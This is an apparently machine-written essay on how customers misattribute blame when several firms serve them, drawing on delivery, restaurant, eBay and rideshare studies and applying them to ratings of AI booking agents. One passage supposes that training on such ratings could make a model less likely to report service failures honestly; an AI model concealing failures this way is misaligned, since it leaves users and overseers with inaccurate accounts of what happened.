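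Customers had a delivery problem and reported it under delivery, so nothing here suggests a mistaken belief. The next shopper is right to use the report, since the same courier may well deliver their parcel. But the seller loses the sale, which is fair if the seller chose the courier and less fair if the platform did. If the platform then takes the seller's falling sales as a sign that people don't like the goods, it wrongly blames the goods for a delivery problem, even though the original rating was accurate.

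### Prices, restaurants and a misplaced factor of 100

Price differs from a late courier because the party being rated usually sets it. *The Impact of Prices on Firm Reputation* (Luca and Reshef, 2020) compares ratings of the same dish shortly before and after its price changed, using orders placed through the review site Yelp between 2013 and January 2019. Customers could rate the experience as Great, OK or Bad, coded as 3, 2 and 1. Restaurants seldom change a dish's recipe within a few days of raising its price, so a sudden drop in ratings probably comes from the price.

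Luca and Reshef found that ratings fell when prices rose, but their headline figure appears to be about 100 times too large. They report that a 1% price rise lowers the average rating by 3% to 5%, and the published version of their paper, *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation*, repeats this. Their formula uses the natural logarithm of the price, and the headline figure treats a 1% rise as if it added 1 to that logarithm, when it adds only about 0.01. In the main analysis of sharp price changes, the estimated coefficient is −0.112, so the predicted change in the rating for a 1% rise is about −0.001.

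| Price rise | Change in rating from the logarithm | Change if each 1% cost 0.112 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.001 | −0.11 |
| 9%, the average rise in this sample | −0.010 | −1.0 |
| $7 to $9, an item in the data | −0.028 | −3.2 |
| 100% | −0.078 | −11.2 |

The right-hand column can't be correct. The scale runs from 1 to 3, so no rating can fall by more than 2, but by the column's figures a $2 increase on one dish would lower the rating by 3.2.

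The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Yelp passes deliveries to partner firms, some of which were slower than others to update menus. For short periods, customers therefore paid different prices for the same dish at the same time, depending on which partner Yelp's software, not the customer, picked. The coefficient in this comparison was −0.075, again negative and again tiny once the logarithm is taken into account.

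Luca and Reshef also asked whether regulars were punishing restaurants for raising prices. The coefficient among first-time customers, who had no old price to resent, was −0.126, so resentment is probably not the main cause. They take the slightly larger number as a sign that newcomers expect more from an expensive dish, but the difference between −0.126 and −0.112 is well within the margin of error. Either people rate value for money, or a higher price raises expectations that the dish doesn't meet. Neither explanation requires customers to be wrong about who did what. The restaurant set the price, so a lower rating is a fair comment on the deal, but it misleads readers who take it as a comment on the cooking.

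The cheapest class of restaurants on Yelp averaged 3.4 stars, and the most expensive class averaged 3.6. The gap would probably be wider if stars measured only the food, which suggests that diners also take price into account. However, people who eat at expensive restaurants may also be harder to please, which would narrow the gap too.

The same tables show a much bigger effect from late delivery, which Luca and Reshef included only as a control when estimating the effect of price. Customers who marked their delivery as late gave ratings 0.85 points lower on a scale that spans two points. They were about 61 percentage points less likely to choose Great and 25 points more likely to choose Bad. By the corrected arithmetic, the effect of late delivery is about eleven times that of doubling the price.

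Some of the 0.85 effect comes from differences in who reports lateness. Customers who marked an order late also gave ratings about 0.32 lower on their other orders, so they may be stricter or live where deliveries tend to go wrong. When Luca and Reshef adjusted for each customer's strictness, the effect of lateness fell to roughly 0.7. Customers also report lateness and give their rating on the same form, and someone whose noodles were cold may be more likely to tick "late". In some cases, the kitchen may have caused the delay.

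Yelp invited customers to review the restaurant, but the form asked about their overall experience of the delivery. A customer who answered Bad because the food came an hour late answered the question correctly, and the mistake would be to record that answer as a rating of the restaurant's food. The wording probably also helps to explain why lateness lowers ratings by over 40% of the scale here, while the 0.4-star drop in Nozari and Alavi is 10% of the scale if it runs from one to five. Delay also harms hot food more than it harms a kettle, which must account for some of the difference.

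### Accurate ratings and a wrong average

An average can mislead even when every rating in it is accurate, because the people who rate are a selection of the people who could have. The size of the error has a simple formula:

$$\text{average among raters} - \text{average among all customers} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, Y)}{\bar r}$$

Here r is a customer's chance of leaving a rating, Y is the rating they would leave, and r̄ is the average chance. The covariance Cov(r, Y) is negative if unhappy customers are more likely to rate, positive if happy customers are, and zero if r and Y are unrelated.

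Suppose 200 of 1,000 kettles arrive late, and their owners would give them 4.1 stars on average, while the other owners would give 4.5. If everyone rated, the average would be 4.42. If 20% of the late group and 10% of the others rate, late orders make up a fifth of all orders but a third of the ratings, and the average is 4.37. The error is only about 0.05 stars because late buyers still get the kettle they ordered, so they rate it only 0.4 stars lower.

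A failed booking can lower the average rating more. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 bookings and 50 fail because of the booking service. Travellers whose booking went through would give four stars and the rest one, so the average would be 3.85 if everyone rated. If only 4% of the satisfied travellers and 40% of the disappointed ones rate, the company receives 38 fours and 20 ones, and the average drops to 2.97 even though no traveller exaggerated. A company that treats this average as the model's rating counts the booking service's failures against the model, at about seven times their real frequency.

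Selection can also hide a failure. For 42 hours in June 2017, Alibaba's customers could not choose SF Express, a courier that many of them trusted. Sales dropped, but Emory Business' *How much should logistics matter to online retail platforms?* reports that the logistics ratings hardly changed. Ruomeng Cui, one of the researchers who studied the episode, explains that people rate a delivery after they receive it, and these customers had gone elsewhere, so they had no delivery to rate. The remaining couriers may also have done a decent job for the customers who stayed. If all 50 disappointed travellers in the example closed the window without leaving a rating, the agent's average would be a healthy 4.0.

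The bias depends on how a component fails. A service that charges the card and then reports an error would tend to get more than its share of angry ratings, while one that hangs until the traveller gives up may get almost none. A developer can check for this by using the agent's records to compare the share of failed sessions that were rated with the share of successful ones. If the shares differ, weighting each rating by the inverse of its group's share corrects the average, provided that each group has some ratings and that the people who rated in each group resemble those who didn't.

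### What carries over to AI agents

A customer whose parcel is late feels the delay but may not see who caused it, and the same is true of someone using a slow agent. A traveller waiting for a booking sees only a stalled chat window, whichever component is slow. The marketplace studies make it likely that the wait will affect the traveller's rating, even if the question is about something else. Deshpande and Pendem's two-day threshold suggests that this can happen even when no finishing time was promised. Users probably have their own expectation of how long an agent should take to book a flight, but a study of parcels can't show what it is.

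An AI agent's answer can't be separated from its delivery as a product can. A kettle that arrives a week late boils water as well as one that arrives on time, so a customer can judge the kettle and the delivery separately, and a researcher can say that delivery shouldn't affect the kettle's rating. But if an agent's flight search times out, the model may have fewer flights to choose from, and the traveller gets a worse itinerary as well as a slower one. A delay may also come from work that improves the answer, as it did when Claude Code let its model think for longer. Adjusting ratings for slowness could therefore also remove differences due to how well the model did.

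Shoppers also know that couriers exist, and a tracking page may show when the parcel left the seller. Shoppers who check it can tell a slow seller from a slow courier. Users of an agent that shows only a spinning icon don't get this kind of information. They may therefore misplace more blame than shoppers do, though this is an extrapolation, and they might misplace much less if the agent named the service it was waiting for.

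These effect sizes should not be applied directly to ratings of AI systems. Lateness lowered ratings by a tenth of the scale in one setting and two fifths in another, and both settings involved people waiting for physical goods. A thumbs-up button has only two positions, many agent tasks finish in minutes, and no one has shown that waiting five minutes for a chatbot feels like waiting a day for a parcel. Adding 0.4 to a model's score for every slow session would be arbitrary, because the size of the actual error is unknown. A developer would do better to start by comparing its own ratings across fast and slow sessions that used the same model.

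## Whom customers blame when several firms serve them

A customer who takes off a star for a late parcel may be blaming the courier, the seller, or nobody in particular. Attribution theory, the study of how people infer the causes of events, helps predict which. In the path model of blame, a version of the theory by Malle and colleagues, people consider whether a party caused the harm and whether it meant to. If the harm was unintended, they consider whether the party had a duty to prevent it and was able to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses this model to study how mock jurors divide fault when an AI system is involved.

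Few customers would think a booking service fails on purpose, so their blame should depend on who could have prevented the failure. They seldom know who that was, so they seem to go by what they can observe: which firm is visible, which one appeared to make the decisions, and which one told them the bad news.

### Who seems to be in control

Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI system in their bank-hacking story decided for itself. When the user asked only for money and the system chose to hack banks, participants' blame ratings averaged 74 out of 100 for the system and 50 for the user. When the user ordered the hacking, the system's score fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. When the system chose its own goal as well as the method, its score was almost the same, at 73. So choosing the method was enough to attract this much blame. A booking agent also chooses a method when a traveller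 asks for a flight under $900 and leaves the rest to it.

This may not fully apply to ordinary faults. In their written reasons, participants mentioned intention and foresight most often (26% of explanations), then autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%). A failed booking involves no bad intention and breaks no law, so perhaps only the reasoning about autonomy applies to it.

The researchers also added a developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be a strong cause of the theft and gave the user a smaller causal role, but they judged the AI system as harshly as before. Similarly, reminding a traveller of the booking service may lead them to blame the service more without blaming the model any less.

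### Restaurants and delivery apps

A customer who orders dinner through an app can see two firms, the app and the restaurant. In *It's all your fault!*, Lefebvre, Orlowski and Boman (2024) asked people online to respond to scenarios in which such a delivery went wrong. In the first study, the failures included wrong or missing items, cold food and leaking containers, and the 512 participants attributed them more to the restaurant than to the app.

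Much of this blame may be correct. Restaurants usually pack the bag, so a missing dish is probably the kitchen's mistake, although cold food could be the fault of a slow kitchen or a slow driver.

The second study, an experiment with 252 participants, tested a visible precaution, a time stamp showing when the restaurant received and packed the order. The stamp made participants more willing to order again, and the researchers traced this in their analysis to a change in whom participants blamed. Lefebvre and colleagues recommend that restaurants use the stamp to avoid blame for faults outside their control. It gives customers useful evidence about cold food, because it shows how long the bag spent on the road, but no evidence about a missing dish. If it lowers blame for both, it works partly by making the restaurant look careful, and it would protect a careless restaurant too.

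A survey of 1,084 Americans appears to contradict the first study. In *Co-Blame*, Zion and Hollmann (2019) found that 61.7% of consumers blamed both the restaurant and the app when something went wrong. In a companion report, *Restaurants or Delivery App Companies*, they asked how likely people would be to complain to each firm, and counted answers of 8 to 10 out of 10 as "very likely".

| Fault | Blamed both, at least 1 out of 10 each | Blamed both, at least 5 out of 10 each | Very likely to complain to the restaurant | Very likely to complain to the app |
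|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dish missing or wrong | 54.3% | 22.2% | 50.2% | 30.0% |
| Side dish missing or wrong | 52.0% | 23.4% | 50.7% | 30.6% |
| Unacceptably late | 68.6% | 25.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Wrong temperature | 71.8% | 28.2% | 25.4% | 26.9% |

Question wording could account for the disagreement. Zion and Hollmann had people rate each firm on a separate scale from 0 (no blame) to 10 (a lot). Suppose a customer gives the restaurant 8 and the app 2. The survey's loosest definition counts any score of at least 1 as blame, so this customer blames both firms. A researcher who compares the two scores will say that the customer blames the restaurant. The same people can therefore produce both results. The 61.7% figure depends heavily on the loose definition, and falls to 9.3% if both firms must score at least 7.

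In another survey, of 2,800 people, 76% held the restaurant "at least partially responsible" for errors, according to Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Technomic study* (2016). This survey has the same weakness, because someone who puts nine-tenths of the blame on the app could agree with that statement.

Complaints are a poor measure of whom customers blame. Food at the wrong temperature led the most people to blame both firms but the fewest to say they would complain to either. People may complain to whichever firm can send a missing dish, or not bother if they are only mildly annoyed. Restaurant Business nevertheless reported the complaint figures as showing whom customers blame.

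Zion & Zion, the marketing firm that ran the survey, sells brand strategy and public relations, so it has a commercial interest in finding that both brands suffer. The pattern across faults is still plausible. A missing dish suggests a mistake in the kitchen, while either firm could cause late or cold food, and people spread the blame most widely for those faults.

### Who delivers the bad news

Supply Chain Now's *Blame Follows the Messenger* describes an experiment by Paluzzi, Marzolf and colleagues (2026) on late parcels. All participants received the same order confirmation, shipment notice and delivery confirmation, and their parcels were equally late. Some participants learned of the delay from the retailer, some from the carrier, and some by checking the tracking page themselves.

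Participants blamed the retailer more, and were less willing to buy from it again, when the retailer announced the delay than when the carrier did. Those who found out from the tracking page also responded better than those who heard from the retailer. Blame for the carrier also depended on who announced the delay, but it had no significant effect on whether people would buy from the retailer again. The results held whether or not the delivery was important or the customer already had a relationship with the retailer.

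The facts of the delay were the same in every group, so actual responsibility can't explain the differences in blame. The retailer may have looked more involved in the delivery because of its message. Supply Chain Now reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and they concern what people said they would do.

Customers may also dislike whoever brings bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) describes eleven experiments in which people disliked innocent messengers, including one who only reported the result of a random draw. People didn't dislike bystanders in the same way. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected and weaker when people knew that the messenger meant well. A star rating can't distinguish disliking a messenger from thinking that the messenger caused the problem.

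Apologising for a short delay can make customers less likely to order again. *When Apology Isn't the Best Policy* (Jenkins, Fombelle and Steffel, 2019) reports a field experiment with 3,083 customers of a restaurant delivery service whose orders came up to 15 minutes late. The company apologised to only some of them. Over the next 90 days, 74.8% of those who received an apology ordered again, compared with 78.8% of those who didn't. Satisfaction, trust and willingness to recommend the service were also lower after an apology, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, though only 440 customers answered that survey.

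The researchers think many customers hadn't noticed the delay, or hadn't thought of it as a failure, until the company apologised. According to Northeastern Global News' *The customer might always be right, but apologies actually backfire*, later work found that customers were more satisfied after a plain notice of the new delivery time than after an apology, but that apologies helped when customers already knew about the mistake. Belk College of Business' *The Science of Silence* gives a cancelled flight as an example of a failure that calls for an apology. This fits the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues in which people preferred a shopping assistant that apologised, and it suggests that an agent should apologise for a failed booking but not for a pause nobody noticed.

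There is some evidence that people take bad news better from a machine. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared AI and human agents making offers to consumers. When an offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to accept it, and more satisfied, if it came from an AI. When it was better than expected, they responded better to a human. But the study only compared AI agents with human ones, so it doesn't show that an AI avoids blame for bad news it delivers. A disappointing price is also different from a failure after the customer has agreed to buy.

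### One bad seller and the whole of eBay

Customers can also blame an entire platform for one firm's failure. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, tested this on eBay, where independent sellers supply the goods. A bad purchase should put buyers off that seller if they see eBay only as a way to reach sellers, but it should put them off eBay's other sellers too if they treat each purchase as evidence of what eBay is like.

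To test this, Nosko and Tadelis needed to know which sellers were good. eBay's public score, "percent positive", was the share of a seller's feedback that was positive. It was little help because the median was 100%, and a score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. The scores also overstated how happy buyers were. In October 2011, 0.39% of 44 million transactions received negative feedback, but more than 1% led to a formal dispute, which takes more effort. Many unhappy buyers probably left no feedback, because it was not anonymous and sellers sometimes harassed buyers who left bad reviews.

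The researchers therefore counted silence against the seller. They called the new measure effective percent positive, or EPP:

$$\text{EPP} = \frac{\text{positive ratings}}{\text{all transactions, rated or not}}$$

Two sellers with 99 positive ratings and one negative each both have a public score of 99%. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, their EPPs (positive ratings divided by sales) are 82.5% and 66%. EPP varied far more than the public score, with a mean of 64%. Buyers from high-EPP sellers were also less likely to open a dispute or leave bad feedback, even when the sellers' public scores were similar.

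Buyers couldn't see a seller's EPP, the share of all sales that received positive feedback, because eBay did not show how many sales a seller had made. Nosko and Tadelis could treat buyers almost as if they had been matched with better or worse sellers by chance. They followed 935,326 people from when they joined eBay in 2011 until May 2014. After buying from a seller in the top quarter for EPP, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than after buying from one in the bottom quarter, but only about 2 points more likely to return to the same seller. Since a return to the seller is also a return to eBay, roughly half of the gain seems to have gone to sellers who had no part in the original purchase, though the samples for the two results differ slightly.

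New buyers reacted most. A ten-point rise in EPP raised the chance of another purchase by 3.3 points when it was the buyer's third transaction, but by only 0.2 points after the thousandth. This is what one would expect if buyers learn about eBay by Bayesian updating, which means revising an existing belief in proportion to the new evidence. A simple version is

$$\text{expected share of good purchases} = \frac{a + g}{a + b + g + f}$$

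where g and f are the good and bad purchases a buyer has made, and a and b express the buyer's initial opinion as if it came from earlier purchases. With a = 9 and b = 1, a newcomer expects 90% of purchases to go well. If the first goes badly, that falls to 82%. After 50 good purchases, one bad one lowers the expectation only from 98% to 97%. The effect was weaker at the first two purchases than at the third, perhaps because many people come to eBay for one rare item and would leave anyway.

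Buyers might still have picked up clues to quality that the data didn't record, so the researchers ran an experiment. From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, eBay ranked high-EPP sellers higher in search results for 10% of its US traffic. The average EPP of the seller in a purchase rose only slightly, from 61.6% to 62.3%. People were no less likely to buy during the experiment, so the new ranking didn't seem to hide what they wanted. Over the following 180 days, 61.9% of the treated users bought again, compared with 61.6% of the others.

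That difference of 0.3 points probably overstates the effect. Newcomers return less often, and they made up slightly less of the treated group (26.7%) than of the control group (27.0%). With more than 12 million users, chance is unlikely to explain even so small a gap. When Nosko and Tadelis adjusted for users' past purchases and searches, the effect fell to 0.1 points but remained statistically significant. The experiment also implied that a ten-point rise in EPP would make people who bought something about 2.5 points more likely to return. That estimate has a wide margin of error but is close to the one from ordinary purchases.

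Nobody asked these buyers whom they blamed. Some may have left because they concluded, correctly, that eBay allowed poor sellers to trade. The effect on other sellers is the same whatever the buyers believed. Similarly, if a traveller stops using an AI agent after one booking service fails, every component loses a user, and the company's usage figures don't show which one was responsible. The company could also treat missing ratings as a sign of bad experiences, but with care. About 65% of eBay transactions received feedback, so a missing rating was unusual enough to be informative. It is much weaker evidence of a bad experience where most users never rate anything.

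### When one company does the whole job

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, began delivering its own parcels in 2010. In *Outsource Delivery or Build Your Own Service?*, Wu, Chen and Naik point out that when an outside courier delivers a broken product, the customer can't tell whether it broke before or during delivery. If the retailer delivers the product itself, it is responsible either way.

A study of 250,055 transactions over ten years in 416 cities, along with more than 6.7 million reviews, found that the company's own delivery service raised customers' monthly spending by 7.8% and total sales in a city by 11.9% on average. It helped more in cities where customers had less trust, and among people who bought infrequently. In the eBay results, too, the least experienced customers reacted most to quality.

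These gains don't measure the value of knowing whom to blame, because JD.com's service also delivered parcels better. Although a customer with a broken kettle now knows which company is responsible, JD.com still has to find out whether the warehouse or the driver broke it. Similarly, if an AI company ran its own model, harness and booking service, users would be right to blame the company for a failure, but it couldn't tell from their ratings which component to fix.

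### Predictions for the travel-booking agent

The claims below are predictions, mostly drawn from studies of parcels and meals. A company could test them by simulating bookings and making the booking service fail on purpose, so that it knows the true cause. It would randomly vary one feature of the agent and ask travellers to rate the model and the service separately.

The main prediction is that a model will receive lower ratings when it reports a service's failure than when the service reports the failure itself. In a test of this, half the travellers would read "We could not issue your ticket" in the model's own message, and the other half would read the same words in a notice under the booking service's name. The late-parcel experiment suggests that the first group will blame the model more. Work by Garvey and colleagues suggests that travellers may be more lenient with an AI than with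 a human travel agent, but this should not remove the difference between the groups, since both are dealing with an AI. If the prediction holds, training on such ratings could make a model less likely to report failures honestly.

| What the company varies | Prediction | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the booking service, or the traveller names one | Travellers blame the model more when the agent picked | Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story |
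| The chat shows when the agent checked the fare and sent the order, or doesn't | Travellers who see the times blame the model less, even if it entered the wrong date | The restaurant's time stamp |
| Travellers score each component, or name one culprit | Many who name only the model would also give the service some blame | The delivery-app surveys |
| The agent apologises for a short pause, or says nothing | Travellers who receive the apology give lower ratings | Jenkins and colleagues' field experiment |
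| The failure comes on a traveller's third booking, or the fiftieth | The newer user is more likely to give up the whole agent | Nosko and Tadelis |

The time-stamp prediction matters most to anyone who plans to show users more of an agent's work. Showing the times makes ratings more accurate if it reduces blame on the agent only when the service was at fault. If it reduces that blame regardless, users will instead blame the agent too little for its own mistakes.

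Very few travellers are likely to blame the harness or the inference provider by name, because most don't know that they exist. Faults in either will count against the model or the company whose name is on the chat window. This is the safest prediction because it matches what happened with Claude Code and Kimi. The survey by Major and colleagues suggests that experience won't correct the error, because people who used Alexa more often were more likely to mistake another company's skill for Amazon's own.

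It is harder to predict how travellers will divide blame between the model and a booking service they can see. Those who are told clearly what each one did might blame the service slightly more, as in the bank-hacking study. Those who see only the model's final message will probably blame the model.

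## Asking raters about separate components and excluding ratings

A company can choose what to ask travellers, although it can't control whom they blame. The shortest form has one overall question. A company can also ask about each component separately, ask for a reason after a low rating, or check a written complaint and invite the writer to reconsider. These options differ in how much the traveller has to know.

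| What the form asks | What the traveller has to know | What a traveller who doesn't know may do |
|---|---|---|
| "How was your booking?" | Whether they are satisfied | (Everyone knows this) |
| "How was the assistant? How was the booking service?" | Which of them did what | Guess, or give both the same score |
| "What went wrong?", with a menu, after a low rating | The cause | Pick whichever option sounds closest |
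| "Your comment seems to be about the airline. Do you want to change it?" | Whether the suggestion is right | Accept a false correction |

### The halo effect

Separate questions don't guarantee separate judgements. The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression of a person or product to colour opinions about its particular qualities. Edward Thorndike, a psychologist, first described it in 1920 after studying how military officers evaluated their juniors, according to Lasky (2024), in *Halo effect*. A simple way to write it is

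$$r_k = (1-h)\,v_k + h\,O$$

where r is the score a traveller gives component k, v is the score they would give if they judged it alone, O is their overall impression, and h is the strength of the halo, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the booking service fails. Judged alone, the model deserves 4 stars and the service 1, and the traveller's overall impression is also 1. If h is 0.5, the model gets 2.5 and the service gets 1, so the model loses 1.5 stars for the service's failure even though the form had a separate question for the service. If h is 1, both get 1 and the extra question didn't help.

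The gap between the two answers is more reliable than either answer alone. The overall impression affects both equally, so it cancels out. The gap of 1.5 still identifies the service as the weaker component, although the true gap is 3. A company can therefore use the gap to guess which component disappointed a particular traveller. It shouldn't use the gap to score the model, because a mediocre model paired with a terrible service would score well.

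Guests tend to give every aspect of a hotel the same score because rating each one separately takes extra effort, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *The value of rating diversity within multidimensional rating system*. A guest who gives five fours may therefore have a strong general impression (a halo effect), be in a hurry, or be rating a hotel that is equally good at everything.

### How separate questions change the overall rating

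Until January 2009, the travel site TripAdvisor asked diners for one overall rating of a restaurant. It then added optional ratings for food, service, atmosphere and value, while Yelp kept its single question. In *The Value of Multidimensional Rating Systems*, Chen, Hong and Liu (2018) used this change to test whether separate questions affect the overall rating. They compared the same restaurants on both sites, subtracting the change in Yelp's ratings from the change in TripAdvisor's. If a restaurant had hired a better chef, its ratings should have risen on both sites, and the subtraction would remove that rise.

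In a version of the study covering 1,207 New York restaurants, reported in Liu's *Exploring the Mechanisms of Information Sharing* (2018), TripAdvisor's overall ratings rose by 0.154 stars relative to Yelp's. The two sites' ratings had not differed significantly before the change. The study's *Online Appendices* report almost the same figure, 0.153, for 2007 to 2010, but 0.402 when the comparison includes all years. The effect may have grown as TripAdvisor collected more of the separate ratings, but the two sites also had more time to change in other ways.

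Chen, Hong and Liu think diners used the separate ratings to find restaurants that suited them and were happier as a result. If so, the separate ratings helped later customers choose, but this doesn't show whether the raters had divided the credit correctly.

Liu ran an experiment on what goes into an overall rating. Participants read four reviews of a restaurant, imagined that the experiences were their own, and rated it. They then divided 100 points among the aspects according to how much each had mattered. People who had given only an overall rating assigned about 40 points to food and 16 to value. Those who had rated the four aspects first assigned about 18 to food and 37 to value. Liu concludes that separate questions make people consider all the aspects, but the second group's weights were hardly more even than the first's, because value had replaced food as the dominant aspect. Liu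 lists the value question last, so if the form used the same order, people may have been relying on the answer they had just given. On the real sites, however, value counted for less after TripAdvisor's change.

Overall ratings hardly differed between the groups in this experiment. Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues (2020), in *When the Stars Shine Too Bright*, object that summarising four short reviews is a poor substitute for eating a meal. In seven experiments, they found that asking about components separately can raise or lower the overall rating.

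In one experiment, 166 people read about a restaurant with excellent food and service but unpleasant surroundings. Those who gave only an overall rating averaged 6.23 on a nine-star scale, while those who first rated food, service, value and atmosphere averaged 6.75, probably because three of the four questions reminded them of something good. In another experiment, people who were first asked about a short film's weaker points rated it about one star lower overall. When the researchers asked about ten aspects of the restaurant instead of four or five, the average overall rating did not differ significantly from that of people who gave only an overall rating.

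Schneider and colleagues think people build an overall judgement from whatever is freshest in their minds. Another set of ten experiments, on mediocre experiences, suggests a different cause. People gave these experiences higher overall ratings when they also scored specific aspects, but not when they commented on those aspects in their own words. They seemed to be trying not to count the same flaw twice. This would help an AI company, because part of the complaint would move from the overall rating to the rating of the component that caused it.

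Whichever explanation is right, adding questions may change a company's overall rating even if its agent stays the same. A form that asks about the agent's wording, speed and choice of flight would probably raise the rating of a failed booking, and one that asks only about payment would probably lower it. Asking the overall question first reduces the problem but may not remove it. In one of Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the rise was 0.27 stars when the separate questions came first and 0.19 when they came last, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. It would be safer to put the overall question on its own screen and record the answer before showing any others.

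Separate questions seem to improve written comments. On TripAdvisor, people who only sometimes filled in the separate ratings wrote about 32 more words when they did, and covered more aspects of the restaurant. A traveller who has just scored the booking service may be more likely to mention what it did.

### Separate ratings for delivery

Marketplaces also differ in whether they subdivide ratings. Tmall asks customers to rate delivery, the product and customer service separately. Amazon takes one rating for a product, and customers can mention delivery only in their written review. Deshpande and Pendem found that Tmall's customers mark delivery down when parcels come late, but in records of orders from January to July 2017, customers gave hardly any extra credit when parcels came early. A rating of punctuality should work roughly this way.

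Publishing the ratings may also change how suppliers behave. Researchers who had data on nearly 160 million of these orders built a mathematical model of a supplier and a retailer. It predicts that suppliers will promise faster delivery when shoppers can see delivery ratings, but that publishing the ratings is profitable only if customers value faster delivery by more than the extra shipping costs. As predicted, suppliers in the Tmall data promised delivery 3.9 hours sooner when ratings were visible, a 7.4% reduction from an average of about 53 hours. But product and delivery ratings always appeared together or not at all, so the delivery ratings may not explain the whole reduction.

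None of this measures misattribution, but it suggests another use for separate ratings. While travellers blame the model for failed bookings, the booking service loses little by being unreliable. The service would have more reason to fix its faults if travellers could see a separate score for it.

### Prompting reviewers to reconsider

A form can also intervene after someone writes an unfair review. In *Reputation Agent*, Toxtli, Richmond-Fuller and Savage (2020) describe a tool they built to do this for reviews of drivers, couriers and freelancers.

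1. Two people read 1,000 real reviews for each platform and labelled each one according to whether it judged the worker's performance or something outside the worker's control. They followed the platform's own policies, and a third person settled disagreements.
2. The researchers trained a text classifier on these labels.
3. When a reviewer finished writing, the classifier checked the text.
4. If it found that the review blamed the worker for something outside their control, a message beside the text box explained the problem and suggested a rewrite.

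The experiment had 480 participants, each assigned to a platform they had used as a customer. They imagined a bad experience that was not the worker's fault. In the Uber version, the driver was polite and followed the recommended route, but heavy traffic made the passenger miss a meeting and lose a client. Participants then reviewed the worker in a text box, with or without star ratings and with or without the tool. The three platforms and four review forms made 12 groups of 40.

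In the Uber scenario, 10% of the reviews written in the plain text box were fair to the driver. With the tool, the share rose to as much as 70%. Across the three platforms, about two-thirds of the people who first wrote an unfair review corrected it. The correction rate was highest for GrubHub, a food delivery app, at up to 81%, and lowest for Upwork, a freelancing site, at 53% to 58%.

The other 46 people refused to change their reviews. Toxtli and colleagues sorted their reasons into four main groups:

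- 36% wanted more time or information before rewriting.
- 25% thought the worker should have done more, whatever the platform's policy was. One said that drivers should know the best routes without looking at the GPS.
- 21% felt that changing an honest review would be lying.
- 13% wanted to warn other customers and didn't mind whom they blamed.

The second group had a reasonable argument. Whether traffic is outside a driver's control depends on whether the driver could have taken another road, and a platform's policy doesn't determine that. An AI company would face the same problem when a model picks an unreliable booking service.

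The results probably overstate what a prompt would achieve for an AI agent. The scenarios told participants what had gone wrong, but a traveller may not know. The classifier read only the review, so it could recognise a complaint about traffic but couldn't check whether there had been any. Participants also had nothing at stake, and some may have written what they thought the message called for. The researchers judged the fairness of the text, not the star rating. Someone who rewrites a comment to excuse the driver may still leave one star, and a company that trains a model on the ratings would gain nothing.

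The tool worked less well for Uber when the form also had star ratings. Toxtli and colleagues traced this to a menu that listed "poor route" as a problem with the driver. Several people picked it and then wrote at length about the traffic, despite the prompt. GrubHub's form distinguished the worker from the platform, and its star ratings were associated with slightly more fair reviews.

### How Uber drops ratings

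An exclusion rule leaves the rating as it is but removes it from a party's score if the cause lay outside that party's control. Uber's rule works like this:

1. A rider gives a trip fewer than five stars.
2. The app asks for a reason and offers a list.
3. Uber compares the reason with those it considers outside the driver's control.
4. If it finds a match, it leaves the rating out of the driver's average. Otherwise the rating counts.

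Uber's reasons for excluding a rating have changed over time. *Updates to the Rating System* introduced the rule that complaints about the route or another passenger on a shared trip would no longer count. In *Ratings, rider feedback, and what it means* (2019), the company listed traffic, payment problems and problems with shared trips as reasons for dropping a rating. But it still treated navigation complaints as feedback for the driver, since a rider might think the driver should have known the area better. By 2023, *Uber has your back with star ratings* included poor navigation among the excluded reasons, along with mechanical problems and wrong pickup locations. A driver's rating for a bad route could therefore count in one year and not in another, even if the driver had done the same thing.

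Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings. If the rest are five stars, one undeserved one-star rating lowers the average only to 4.992, but 25 lower it to 4.8. Excluding such ratings therefore matters most to drivers who often face the same problem, such as those who work in a congested city centre.

The rule has two weaknesses that an AI company would inherit. First, a single reason can exclude the whole rating. If the traffic was bad and the driver was rude, a rider who selects traffic also erases the complaint about rudeness. Second, the rule applies only to low ratings, so a driver who gets five stars because the roads were empty keeps that rating. Similarly, excluding the one-star ratings caused by a booking service but keeping the five-star ratings caused by an airline's sale would make a model's average too high.

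### How Amazon strikes through feedback

Amazon's rule covers buyers' feedback about sellers. Amazon looks at the comment instead of asking for a reason. In *Negative feedback out of seller's control*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, a moderator describes the two cases in which a complaint about shipping may qualify under the rule.

1. Amazon checks how the order was shipped. Either Amazon fulfilled the order itself, or the seller posted it using Buy Shipping, Amazon's service for buying postage. If the seller bought postage elsewhere, the seller is responsible and the feedback stands.
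2. If Amazon fulfilled the order, the entire comment must be about the delivery. If the seller used Buy Shipping, the seller must have posted the parcel on time, and the entire comment must be about its being late or not arriving.
3. If the comment passes, Amazon crosses it out and adds a note. For its own deliveries, the note says that Amazon takes responsibility. For Buy Shipping, it says that the problem was not due to the seller.

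The word "entire" decides what happens to mixed comments. Applied literally, the rule would give these results:

| Comment | Amazon fulfilled the order | Seller posted it on time using Buy Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| "It came a week late." | Crossed out | Crossed out |
| "They left it out in the rain." | Crossed out | Stays |
| "It came a week late and the kettle leaks." | Stays | Stays |

The last comment is odd because neither half would count on its own. A seller in another thread, *Seller is getting strike-through FBM feedback removal. How?*, quotes a rule under which Amazon removes feedback that is entirely a product review. Amazon would therefore remove "The kettle leaks" and cross out "It came a week late". Together, they count as feedback about the seller, who may have caused neither problem. But the strict wording also protects valid complaints that a looser rule would exclude, such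 as "It came late and the seller ignored my messages".

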